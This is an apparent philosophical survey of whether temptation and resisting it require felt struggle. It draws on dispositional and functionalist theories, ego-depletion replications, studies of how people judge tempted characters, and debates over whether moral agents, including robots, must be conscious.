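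Hill does offer an argument connecting feelings with dispositions. He says that anyone who feels a desire to do something has a motive for doing it, and that if the act is within her power, there must be some chance that she will do it. If Hill is right, the man who feels the pull of the money but is so disciplined that he would not give in under any conditions could not exist. That man seemed to differ from Anna only in what he felt, but on Hill's argument anyone who feels such a pull also has at least a slight disposition to act.

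The argument is doubtful, though. A one-kilogram weight presses down on its side of a pair of scales even when there are fifty kilograms on the other side and it has no chance of tipping them. Perhaps a desire can also press on someone when there is no chance that they will act on it.

### Dispositions to feel

The mixed account keeps both the dispositions and the feelings. Its most developed version is Schwitzgebel's theory of belief. He argues that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to fit a "dispositional stereotype", the pattern of dispositions that people associate with that belief. Some are dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised if the beer is gone, and others to enter further mental states, for instance by concluding that there is beer in the house.

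No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. A believer only has to fit the pattern well enough, and what counts as well enough depends partly on why we are asking. Circumstances can also excuse a person from showing a disposition. A man who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to his guests, but this doesn't count against his believing that he has some. Schwitzgebel treats the super-Spartans in the same way. Their code explains why they don't behave like people in pain, and they still have the experiences and thoughts of people in pain. He claims Ryle as a forerunner, though a wavering one, because Ryle included a tendency to have certain feelings in his description of belief.

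Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extended the theory to desire, love, gratitude and every other attitude. He gives no account of temptation, but the theory is easy to extend to it. Ben fits the pattern for being tempted to take the money when he tends to look at the box, linger over it, and take the money if his resolve fails. The pattern also includes tendencies to feel a pull at the sight of the notes, unease when he imagines pocketing them, and relief once the box is locked. It includes tendencies to think up excuses and to reopen a question he has already settled.

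According to Schwitzgebel, a person can have an attitude that lasts only a moment, provided that she has a good range of the dispositions that go with it during that moment. If she has the typical experience but only a few of the dispositions, she has a "wraith" of the attitude. A treasurer who felt one pang at the sight of the money, but had no inclination to touch it and thought no more about it, would have had a wraith of a temptation.

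The theory also allows for people who are only partly tempted. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies to a friend that her son smokes marijuana, yet is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Ben might likewise find the money attractive whenever he thinks of his overdraft and repellent whenever he thinks of the members. If someone asks whether he was really tempted, the best answer may be to describe how he wavered.

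Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that neither the extra dispositions nor the looser idea of a stereotype rescues the dispositional theory of belief. For temptation, the main worry is that the theory is deliberately superficial, describing a pattern without explaining what produces it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges, has criticised theories of desire like Schwitzgebel's for neglecting what science might tell us about why the dispositions go together. A struggle in particular seems to require causes, as Ryle's comparison of agitation to an eddy suggests.

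Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether dispositions cause anything, though he says it would suit him if they did. He also has no serious objection to a functionalism that treats feelings as basic, alongside the other states it relates to one another. So we can combine the two approaches by adding a sixth clause to the functional definition: D tends to make the person feel a pull towards A, and resisting D tends to make her feel strain. This mixed account also explains what produces the struggle.

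### A pull that the agent never notices

Suppose again that Ben is absorbed in a telephone call and feels no pull, while his eyes keep returning to the box. This time his hand also drifts towards the lid, and he draws it back without pausing in his sentence. If J made him draw it back, then on the functional definition he resisted a temptation without knowing it. The six-clause version gives the same result, because it requires only a tendency to feel a pull.

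A phenomenal theorist who thinks that temptation requires felt desire can deny that Ben was tempted, but then she must treat it as loose talk when people say "I hadn't realised how tempted I was", as they sometimes do. Alternatively, she can say that Ben felt a pull without noticing it, as someone may hear the hum of a fridge but notice it only when it stops. This is possible, but then the evidence that he felt anything is the behaviour of his eyes and hand, which the functionalist also cites. The phenomenal account owes much of its appeal to introspection, which provides no evidence of a felt desire in this case.

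She would do better to give up the claim about temptation and keep a claim about struggle. Even if Ben was tempted during the call, it would be odd to say that he struggled, since he spent it discussing the fixture list. She can hold that a person may be tempted, and may even resist, without feeling anything, but that a struggle has to be felt.

### A duplicate without experience

Suppose also that each internal state of Ben's double, who has no conscious experience, has the same causes and effects as the corresponding state in Ben. This includes whatever state makes Ben say that he felt a pull.

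The double resisted a temptation according to the five-clause definition, but not according to the version with the sixth clause. On Schwitzgebel's own theory, he might count as an in-between case, because he has two of the three kinds of disposition and no single disposition is necessary. Elsewhere Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who, he stipulates, have conscious experiences. They plainly value molybdenum over gold, and he suggests that they would do so even if they were balsa wood all the way through. The example shows that he doesn't think it matters what a mind is made of, but because the aliens are conscious, it doesn't show that he thinks feeling is optional.

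On his way home, the double tells a friend that leaving the money was hard. A functionalist would call this true, because J had to overcome a strong opposing tendency. If "hard" describes how the evening felt, his statement is false, but he isn't lying, and nothing he could check would show him the mistake. This is awkward for the phenomenal account, because the same kinds of state lead Ben to say the same words, and we believe him.

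Some functionalists would deny that such a double is possible. They think that feeling a pull is itself a functional state, so anything organised exactly as Ben is would feel what he feels. On this view, felt desire might well be necessary for temptation, but requiring it would not exclude any being organised in the right way. The double tests the phenomenal account only if two beings could be functionally identical and still feel different things, and facts about temptation in particular will not settle whether they could.

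### A dilemma about feeling

Suppose that feeling and function are separable, so that one can occur without the other. Then Ben's feelings either affected whether he took the money or did not, and either answer is a problem for the phenomenal account.

If they did, perhaps the strain warned Ben that he was close to giving in, and this made him turn his back on the box. The feeling then had a function, but an unfelt signal could presumably have given the same warning, just as a thermostat responds to cold without feeling it. So it seems that the warning mattered rather than the feeling.

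The best reply is that a substitute can achieve the same result without being part of the same activity. A pilgrim can reach a shrine by bus, but she has not made the pilgrimage on foot. Similarly, the double may get home without the money and without having struggled. This reply works only if feeling is as essential to a struggle as walking is to a pilgrimage on foot. A phenomenal theorist can point out that people talk about a struggle as something they went through. Functionalists will answer that what someone goes through is a conflict with a strong desire, and that a desire can be strong without being felt. The reply shows that the phenomenal account is coherent but does not establish that it is true.

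If the feelings made no difference to whether Ben took the money, they cannot explain why he left it, but they could still be part of his struggle. Suffering, for example, is part of an ordeal, though it is not usually what gets people through it.

This is a good reply as long as the feelings had some effects. If they had none, feeling torn did not cause Ben to tell his friend that he felt torn. He would have said it anyway, as the double did, and his saying it is no evidence that he felt anything. A safer claim is that the feelings affected what Ben remembered and said afterwards, but not what happened to the money. That gives them a function again, and a functionalist will ask whether an unfelt state could have served just as well. The phenomenal theorist can only repeat her earlier reply that an unfelt state could have led Ben to tell the same story, but the story would not have been true.

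## Experiments on resisting temptation and on praise for it, since 1998

Philosophers who disagree about whether Ben's feelings mattered have mostly argued from imagined cases. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tried to wear out people's self-control, asked people about their desires several times a day, and told them stories about characters like Anna and Ben to find out which character they admire more. The experiments on resisting may show how much resistance depends on felt effort, and those on praise may show whether people value a struggle for itself or for what it reveals about the person.

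### Three explanations of self-control

Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, gives the example of Sue, who badly wants the cigarette in front of her but thinks she has most reason not to smoke it. Her therapist has taught her to picture a pair of cancerous lungs whenever she feels the urge. She pictures them, the picture revolts her, and she leaves the cigarette alone. Henden distinguishes three types of theory about what made her do this:

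- The desire account: Sue has a further desire, to do what she has most reason to do, and it led her to use the technique.
- The cognitive-dispositional account: the craving set off a disposition to think about lungs. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, who defend this account, say that no further desire is necessary, because people do not have thoughts on purpose.
- The volitional account: Sue controlled herself by an act of will, which is independent of the desires and dispositions she happened to have.

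Henden tests the desire account on a version of Sue who is so depressed that she no longer cares how her life goes. If the account is right, she can't control herself until the missing desire returns. But some severely depressed people do manage to control their thoughts with techniques like Sue's. Henden suggests that an intention can keep motivating someone after the desire behind it has gone, as long as she doesn't reconsider it. He also argues that having the further desire is not enough for self-control. Joe wants to act sensibly, knows he should stay at home before a working day, and is perfectly able to, but he lets himself drift out to a bar with a friend because it will be fun.

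The cognitive-dispositional account is close to Ryle's view of strength of will. Henden objects that when a craving already occupies Sue's attention, the thought of lungs won't just occur to her. She has to turn her attention to it and keep it there, which takes deliberate effort. This objection is plausible while the technique is new. After a year of practice, though, the lungs might come to mind as readily as the craving does, and Sue could then control herself without effort.

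R. Jay Wallace, who defends a volitional account, rejects the idea that desires are forces whose balance settles what people do, because he thinks it turns a person into a bystander to her own actions. On his view, the strength of a desire depends on how things seem to the person who has it. A strong desire fixes her thoughts intensely on the pleasure to come, but she could still have resisted with the same desires and thoughts. Henden replies that something must explain why she resists on one occasion and not on another, which is the difficulty Campbell faced. Henden's own explanation is will-power, a general ability to make a mental effort when one's inclinations get in the way of deciding or acting. People can use it for bad ends. In an example from Alfred Mele, a nervous youth steels himself to break into a neighbour's house although he thinks he should not. Henden says the youth may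 be showing will-power, but not self-control.

Wallace treats the strength of a desire as a matter of experience, which suits the phenomenal account of temptation. Henden gives less support to a phenomenal account of resistance, because he does not make clear whether mental effort has to be felt. He mentions the psychologist Dornic's definition of effort as causing attention to increase, which an unfelt process could do. Dornic adds that the person initiates the increase consciously, but someone can do a thing consciously, in the sense of knowing that she is doing it, without feeling any strain.

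### Refusing to reopen the question

Suppose Ben resolved on his way to the clubhouse not to touch the money. On Richard Holton's view, as set out in *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023), Ben then intends to leave the money and also intends not to let anything deflect him from that intention. Holton thinks people need the second intention because temptation often changes their minds about what is best. Once Ben starts to think that borrowing fifty pounds would be reasonable, his judgement will no longer help him, so he has to avoid reopening the question. For Holton, willpower is the ability to do this. He uses "weakness of will" for being too ready to give up a resolution, and treats acting against one's better judgement as a separate failing.

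Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts Ben to take the money also tempts him to drop the second intention. Someone desperate to know what happens in the next episode has as much reason to reconsider her resolution to stop watching as she has to watch. Liberman replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which has its own support because people want to be the kind of person who carries out plans. Bruxvoort answers that temptation tends to overwhelm desires, and that carrying out plans well doesn't require keeping every resolution. A runner who never departs from her training plan, for example, is likely to injure herself. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted. This may be good advice for the long term, but developing such a character takes time, so it won't help Ben much with the temptation he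 faces now.

Henden also thinks Holton's account is too narrow. A man who is offered a drink and unexpectedly wants it can resist without having made a resolution. Willpower can even help people abandon a resolution. Someone who has resolved to stay in for the evening, and then remembers that tomorrow is a bank holiday, may need willpower to leave his comfortable chair and meet his friend. So refusing to reconsider a resolution is probably one use of willpower among several.

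### Ego depletion

Holton argued that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle, and he relied partly on experiments about what psychologists call "ego depletion". Roy Baumeister and three colleagues published the best known of these in 1998. They put 67 hungry students, one at a time, in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone, some could eat the cookies, and others saw no food. All of them then worked on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes, the cookie eaters after about nineteen, and those who saw no food after about twenty-one. Baumeister argued that resisting the cookies had used up some of a limited supply of self-control.

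If this were right, it would provide a way to measure effort apart from the outcome, which James's formula lacked. After both had locked the box, Ben should give up on a difficult puzzle sooner than Anna, and the difference would measure how much effort he had made.

Psychologists usually report such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the radish experiment, *d* was well over 1. A 2010 review pooled 198 tests of ego depletion and found an average *d* of 0.62. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results may be too high.

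Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis therefore coordinated a replication, published in 2016, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key when a word contained the letter "e". One group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the "e". Everyone then did a second task that required ignoring misleading information. The group that had held back did hardly any worse, with a *d* of 0.04 and a margin of error that included zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked with Baumeister on ego depletion, and many colleagues reported results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures. The *d* was 0.06, again too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers included the participants they had excluded under their own rules, the *d* rose to 0.08, which was statistically significant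 but tiny.

Neither project repeated the radish experiment, and Baumeister's supporters could fairly object that pressing a key at the wrong moment isn't much of a temptation. But if self-control drew on a general supply, as they had claimed, any task that used it should have had an effect. Participants in the 2016 project also rated the harder version of the first task as more effortful, yet showed no measurable effect afterwards. These results remove the best reason for thinking that later tiredness measures effort, though they do not show that effort is unreal. Holton still has his philosophical arguments for a separate faculty of willpower, but he can no longer cite the earlier experiments as support. People's beliefs about self-control may also matter. Bermúdez, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *What's inside is all that counts?*, cite evidence that people who think of it as a limited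 resource do worse on tests of it.

### Desire and resistance during an ordinary day

Laboratory tasks may have little in common with temptation outside the laboratory. In a 2012 study, Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues gave beepers to 205 adults in Germany and signalled them several times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported whether they had a desire, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, of which a little under half conflicted at least somewhat with another goal. They tried to resist about 42 per cent of all the desires. They acted on about 17 per cent of those they tried to resist and about 70 per cent of the others.

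Eating the cake may have made people less likely to say that they had tried not to, so their reports don't establish that trying works.

Only some everyday self-control conflicts involve resisting a desire. Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, asked 190 people to reconstruct the previous day. Of the 508 conflicts they described, 41 per cent were about starting something they didn't feel like doing, 21 per cent about keeping going, and 25 per cent about resisting a temptation. The researchers also analysed 14,067 conflicts reported during daily life. Eight strategies were associated with greater success and three with less, but these associations often depended on the kind of conflict. The researchers had expected distraction, for example, to vary in this way, because earlier studies had found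 that it helps children wait for a second marshmallow but is associated with failure when people are trying to persist at something.

People with the most self-control seem to struggle least. Bermúdez and colleagues cite findings that people who reach their goals feel fewer temptations, and that resisting more often makes no difference. In *Don't Mind If I Do*, Gillebaart and Kroese (2020) asked 250 people how often they did things such as recycling and saving energy, and how unpleasant they found them. People who scored higher on a self-control questionnaire found these things somewhat less unpleasant (a correlation of −0.21, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The less unpleasant people found them, the more often they did them (−0.57). Two further studies of eating, exercise and work had similar results. The researchers suggest that people with high self-control do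 what they should partly because they don't mind it.

They acknowledge that they can't tell which came first, since people who recycle every week may get used to it. The questionnaire is also ambiguous. Anna could agree with the item "I am good at resisting temptation" because she has always behaved well around money, although she has had nothing to resist. Psychologists who select people with "high self-control" may therefore be finding more people who resemble Aristotle's virtuous person than his continent one. If so, we would learn little about Ben, who does have a desire to overcome, from the evidence that such people feel little effort.

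### What people can report about their own struggles

Psychologists have good reason to take self-reports seriously. Saunders, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2022), in *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict*, gave 201 people a self-control questionnaire and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. One of the signals appears within a tenth of a second of a mistake, and many researchers had taken it for a sign of the monitoring that self-control requires. The questionnaire predicted how far people had progressed towards their goals months later, but the brain signals did not. The questionnaire and the error signal were almost uncorrelated (−0.02).

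However, this doesn't show that the questionnaire measures experience. People may answer it by remembering how they usually behave, in which case they are reporting their dispositions. Hofmann's participants were closer to reporting experience, because they described desires they had at the time or had just had. This reduces the error James worried about, of remembering an effort one never made. But the signal may have made people notice a desire they would otherwise not have felt. Also, "Did you try to resist?" can mean "Did you feel yourself straining?" or "Did you do anything to stop yourself?"

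Reports of this kind can show that people who say they feel a strong pull are more likely to give in, or that people who say they feel no pull tend to do well. They can't show that temptation without a felt pull is impossible, because a person who has such a temptation won't report it. They also can't show that the feeling affected what people did, because Ben's double, who feels nothing, would give the same answers as Ben every time the beeper went off.

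### Judging the tempted and the untempted

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom studied how people judge those who overcome temptation. According to Big Questions Online's *Is It Better to Overcome Temptation or Never to Feel Tempted?*, they recruited more than 250 children aged three to eight and nearly 400 adults. In one story, two children have each broken something of their mother's, and both tell her the truth. One is tempted to lie and finds it hard to confess. The other finds it easy because she isn't worried about the punishment. Adults tended to say that the tempted child was morally better, whereas children preferred the one who was not tempted.

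In 2024 Ryan McManus and colleagues found the opposite among adults. Their participants compared two adults who had each found a wallet and returned it, and tended to think better of the one who had never wanted to keep the cash. Jonathan Berman and Deborah Small had suggested in 2018 that the preference depends on the temptation. In their experiments, people preferred the tempted character if the temptation was harmless in itself, such as eating pizza after promising oneself to go to the gym, but preferred the untempted character if it was to do something immoral, such as stealing. Berman and Small proposed that people see overcoming a harmless temptation as a sign of willpower, and never having felt an immoral one as a sign of purity.

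Mazzuchi and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in a 2025 working paper, *Temptation and Virtue*. They noticed three differences between the earlier experiments. Starmans and Bloom had described children, while McManus had described adults. Starmans and Bloom's untempted characters disliked the tempting activity in general, like Emma, who tidies her toys and doesn't enjoy playing outside. Mazzuchi and colleagues also thought that Starmans and Bloom's stories, unlike the one about the wallet, were not really about morality. They ran four studies with American adults, who rated the characters on seven-point scales.

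In the first study, 141 participants rated people such as Mary, who is deciding whether to smoke at an asthmatic boy's birthday party. The ratings depended much more on what the characters did than on whether they felt conflicted. Doing the wrong thing lowered a character's rating by almost three points. Among characters who did the right thing, the conflicted ones scored only about an eighth of a point lower on average, which could have been due to chance. Participants were divided, with 69 preferring the unconflicted characters, 41 preferring the conflicted ones, and 31 rating them the same. Characters who did the wrong thing got slightly better ratings if they had felt conflicted about it.

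The second and third studies used stories such as one about two people who have work to do but could watch football instead. In the second study, with 93 participants, tempted characters received 1.1 points more praise than untempted ones, whether the characters were children or adults. In the third, with 328 participants, tempted characters received about 0.9 points more if the untempted character disliked the tempting activity in general, and about 0.5 points more if the story didn't mention this.

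In the fourth study, 310 participants judged eight moral and eight non-moral stories. In the moral stories, they gave the untempted character about 0.45 points more praise. In the non-moral stories, participants who read those stories first gave the tempted character about 0.45 points more, but those who read the moral stories first, or a mixture, praised the two about equally. When asked which character had acted more morally, rather than how much praise each deserved, participants leaned towards the untempted character even in the non-moral stories, which contradicts the answers to the same question in the second and third studies. People's preference for someone who was never tempted to do wrong seems fairly secure, but their preference for someone who overcame a harmless temptation is fragile.

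It is also doubtful that Starmans and Bloom's stories were non-moral. Tidying up one's toys may not be a moral matter, though the characters had promised to do it, but lying to one's mother surely is. A better explanation of the result for the story about lying may be that the untempted child didn't mind the punishment, so telling the truth was no sacrifice for her, and participants admired the other child for making one. In the same way, someone who leaves the cash box alone because he is already rich hasn't shown that he is honest.

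### Whether a virtuous person can be torn

Participants disagreed about Mary, and Long thinks that both of the simple views about temptation and virtue are mistaken. One view is that a virtuous person has no temptations, and the other is that a person deserves credit only for overcoming them. His objection to the second is that Anna may have struggled in the past to become someone who leaves money alone without a thought, as an athlete who clears hurdles easily has trained for years. She may also be someone who would resist if she were tempted. In both cases she deserves credit that someone who saw only this evening would miss.

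Long also imagines a man who constantly feels the urge to kidnap people and torture them to death, but always manages to restrain himself. If overcoming temptation were what made people good, learning how hard he struggles would make us think better of him. Most of us would be horrified, even if we gave him some credit for his restraint and didn't blame him for having the urges.

But Long thinks good people can still be tempted. Someone who has to tell a family that their son has died in a war ought to feel reluctant to do it. Similarly, Long thinks a brave person who runs into a burning building to rescue someone should feel some temptation to stay outside, because she is giving up her safety, whereas a would-be torturer who restrains himself gives up nothing worth having.

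Schuster (2020), in *Complex Harmony*, agrees that good people can feel torn but denies that this makes them tempted. He imagines three mothers, each of whom has to judge an art competition that her insecure daughter has entered with a weak picture. All three judge it fairly. Connie is tempted to cheat to spare her daughter's feelings. She has what Schuster calls motivational conflict, since something moves her towards the wrong act. Veronica isn't tempted, but it pains her to hurt her daughter. She has only evaluative conflict, which means that she cares about something she has to sacrifice. Consuela shuts her daughter out of her mind while she judges and has neither conflict. Schuster thinks Veronica is the best of them, because Connie is drawn to the wrong act and Consuela finds it too easy to judge fairly.

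Schuster argues that a virtuous mother would see the whole of what she was doing. For Veronica, protecting her daughter just is cheating, and cheating doesn't attract her, however much she loves her daughter. This argument is convincing for the competition but less so for the fire. Fear of a fire seems to involve some inclination to get away from it, and it's hard to see what would be left of the fear without that. Long is probably right, then, that a brave person has to restrain herself a little, and Schuster is probably right that an honest person doesn't have to.

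Schuster's distinction also creates a difficulty for anyone who treats felt struggle as the mark of temptation. Veronica may suffer as much as Connie, and both may say afterwards that judging the competition was one of the hardest things they had ever done. Only Connie was tempted, because only she was moved toward cheating. A phenomenal theorist can answer that Connie felt a pull while Veronica felt sorrow. But the theorist then has to say which feeling counts as temptation, and the natural answer is the one that inclines a person to act.

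Experimenters could easily miss the difference between longing to smoke and being sorry to go without. In Mazzuchi's first study, participants read only that Mary felt "very conflicted", which could mean either. Schuster himself doubts whether standard experiments can separate virtuous people from continent ones, since both act the same way for the same reasons.

He also distinguishes being praiseworthy from being virtuous. A poor man who doesn't steal may deserve more praise than a rich one, perhaps because honesty is harder for him to acquire, but it would be odd to call him more honest. This distinction may help explain why participants in Mazzuchi's fourth study answered the question about praise differently from the question about who had acted more morally.

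### Which strategies count as self-control

If people thought of resistance as a felt struggle, they should be unwilling to credit someone who arranges things to avoid the struggle. Bermúdez and colleagues tested this with a story about five students who should be revising for an exam while their friends are going out. Taylor makes an effort to refuse, and keeps resisting when the temptation returns. Sam reminds herself that the bar is loud and makes her ears buzz. Lee puts on headphones and doesn't notice her friends' message. Alex installs an app that locks her phone, so the message never reaches her. Jamie gives up and goes out.

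The researchers asked 147 participants how much effort, impulse control, resistance, willpower and self-control each student had shown, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Taylor scored 90.4, Sam 90.7, Lee 76.6, Alex 75.8 and Jamie 16.1. Participants gave Alex a good deal of credit for self-control even though Alex relied heavily on the app.

In a second study, 149 participants suggested ways for someone to keep a commitment in spite of fear or disgust, such as a doctor who feels sick at the sight of a terrible wound. They proposed 919 strategies that relied only on the person's mind and 344 that used the person's surroundings. They thought the mental strategies took more effort (about 75 out of 100, compared with 60) but recommended them about twice as often. They also rated them as slightly more effective, though the difference was so small that it may not be real. This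 is surprising because Bermúdez and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which changing one's surroundings worked better, for example for students and people trying to quit smoking.

People therefore seem to regard inner effort as typical of self-control but not essential to it. This is some evidence against the view that resisting, as people ordinarily understand it, has to involve a felt struggle. It is weaker evidence about temptation, because in the story Alex was tempted to go out and then locked her phone.

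### What people are praising

Berman and Small's explanation implies that people praise a struggle because it is evidence of willpower. When they hear that Ben wanted the money and left it, they infer that he has willpower, but also that he is the kind of person who wants to steal. In the experiments with moral temptations, people generally praise Ben less than Anna, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they valued felt struggle for itself.

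This isn't conclusive, because people might give credit for the struggle and take credit away for the desire, sometimes more than they gave. Suppose they add one point for a struggle, subtract half a point for a wish to watch television, and subtract one and a half for a wish to steal. Compared with an untempted person, someone who overcomes the wish to watch television then ends up half a point ahead, and someone who overcomes the wish to steal ends up half a point behind. Berman and Small reported roughly this pattern, and it also fits Long's torturer, to whom we give some credit even as we back away from him. But people might be giving the point for willpower rather than for the struggle. To find out, an experimenter would have to describe two people with equally strong temptations and equally firm wills, only one of whom felt any strain.

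Taylor and Sam come closest to this. Taylor keeps pushing the temptation away, while Sam talks herself out of it and begins to find her work interesting. If strain earned extra credit, Taylor should have scored higher, but their scores were almost identical. However, the participants were rating self-control rather than praise. They may also have imagined that Sam was straining too, since she had to keep repeating her technique.

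Mazzuchi and colleagues' third study provides better evidence. The untempted characters felt no struggle in any of the stories, so if praise depended only on felt struggle, it shouldn't have mattered whether they disliked the tempting activity in general. But the figures imply that they received nearly 0.4 points less praise when they disliked it. The tempted characters' ratings barely changed. Participants apparently cared why a character wasn't tempted, and gave less credit to someone like Emma, who was only doing what she would have done anyway.

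These results suggest that people care at least partly about what a struggle, or its absence, reveals about someone's will and character. A dispositional theorist can accept that, since willpower and honesty are dispositions. Even if people admired felt struggle for its own sake, that would not show that being tempted consists in feeling it, because they might admire it in the way they admire anyone who puts up with pain. A more direct test would be to tell people about Ben's double, who hesitates, makes excuses to himself and leaves the money, then reveal that he feels nothing and ask whether they would still praise him. None of these experimenters ran that test.

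## Whether a moral agent must be conscious, since 2004

Anyone who praised Ben's double for leaving the money would be treating him as a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does. Many philosophers think a being must have conscious experience to be a moral agent. The debate has mainly been about computers, which might one day do much of what the double does. It also affects temptation, because a being that can't act for moral reasons can't resist temptation for moral reasons.

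### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is anything that performs acts. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma counts people and dogs as agents, but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. Moral agents are agents who are also accountable for what they do. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, since nobody blames her for waking the neighbours.

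Ben is all three. His double is harder to classify. If only beings that can feel have welfare, nobody could harm the double, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't wrong others.

### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a concept of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They gave three criteria for being an agent:

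- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The heating controller in a block of flats might meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency, which are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. It starts the boiler when the rooms get cold, switches to its night setting unprompted, and learns over a few weeks how early to start so that the flats are warm by seven. Whether it counts as an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A tenant who knows only that the radiators warm up on cold days sees a simple reaction, while an engineer who reads the logs can see that the controller learns.

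Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They suggest treating morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions meet the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For example, if the threshold is that no bedroom may fall below 16 degrees, a heating controller is evil if it lets one fall to 10.

They did not mean that anyone should blame the controller. In passages quoted in *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021), they call an agent accountable for an outcome if it is the source, but say that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. *Do others mind?* similarly rejects the view that only beings with internal mental states can be moral agents. This kind of concept may help engineers decide which part of a system to correct. But it can't distinguish Anna from Ben, because both respect the same threshold when they leave the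 money. And a controller that makes no judgements can't be tempted, because it has nothing to oppose its tendencies with.

### Accountability and shame

Himma's argument, published in full in 2009, starts from a more traditional concept of moral agency. He says that a moral agent needs two capacities. The first is to choose its acts freely, which a person cannot do if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. The second is to know right from wrong, which requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and to apply principles to clear cases.

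Neither capacity is defined in terms of consciousness, but Himma thinks both presuppose it. His main reason is that moral agents are accountable, and praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame.

This reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose Clara dies in her sleep on the night she takes the fifty pounds. Nobody can punish her or make her ashamed, but she is still to blame for the theft. Himma could rightly answer that she was capable of shame when she took the money, but the example still shows that being responsible is different from being affected by blame in the usual way. Some responses to wrongdoing don't depend on shame. If Ben's double had stolen the money, the club could still demand it back and elect another treasurer.

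Himma could reply that the club would also replace a cash box with a broken lock, and that nobody blames the box. So the club's response does not show that the double is responsible. Whether he is responsible depends on whether he can act for moral reasons.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Philosophers use "zombie" for an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Véliz asks whether a zombie that gave to charity, betrayed its friends and apologised afterwards would be a moral agent. She thinks that algorithms already resemble zombies in some of the jobs they do, such as choosing whom to hire. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

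1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. So neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

She describes a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no idea how aching arms feel and no desire to relieve them. She raises the same doubt about a zombie that steps off a woman's foot when the woman says it hurts.

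Véliz also argues that algorithms cannot question their goals. Some algorithms find customers for poor-quality private colleges in the United States by looking for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. These algorithms can't resign or wonder whether it is right to prey on such people. This is a good reason to deny that they are moral agents, but it has nothing to do with feeling. A zombie could appear disgusted by that job and resign, so her case against zombies depends on the third step.

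She defends that step with David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move people to act morally. When we consider hurting someone, she says, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and this guides us. She adds that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no guilt or sympathy. She does not regard them as full moral agents. Psychopaths can feel pain, though, so their case is evidence that moral emotions are necessary. It supports a requirement of sentience only indirectly, because a being that felt nothing could not feel guilt.

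Véliz's view, like the phenomenal account of temptation, relies on felt pulls. Defenders of that account usually discuss the pull of the money, but Véliz holds that an agent can respond to reasons only if it can feel their pull, so Ben must be able to feel drawn towards leaving the money. She also objects to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's description of advanced AI systems as having "drives", because human drives work through felt pulls and a system's goals do not.

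She also has a practical worry that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about whom the law holds liable, but it doesn't show that a zombie could not be responsible. Responsibility can also be shared. A club can blame its committee for never checking the cash box and blame Clara for emptying it.

### Semler on action and moral concepts

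Jen Semler, whose Oxford doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, came to the opposite conclusion. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that tries to build a robot moral agent but cannot make it conscious. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agency requires. She takes for granted that the robot can use information in memory and reasoning, as a zombie can, and denies only that there must be something it is like to be the robot.

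The first capacity is action. Semler says that acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and that people have all of these without feeling them. Her friend Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but Semler objects that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

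A critic can answer that Kaitlyn is conscious, and that this may be why her unfelt states count as beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's mixed account, for example, believing that Switzerland is a country includes a tendency to feel surprised if told it is not. The robot would lack this tendency. But Schwitzgebel also holds that no single disposition is necessary for belief, so a robot with all the other dispositions might come close enough to count as believing it.

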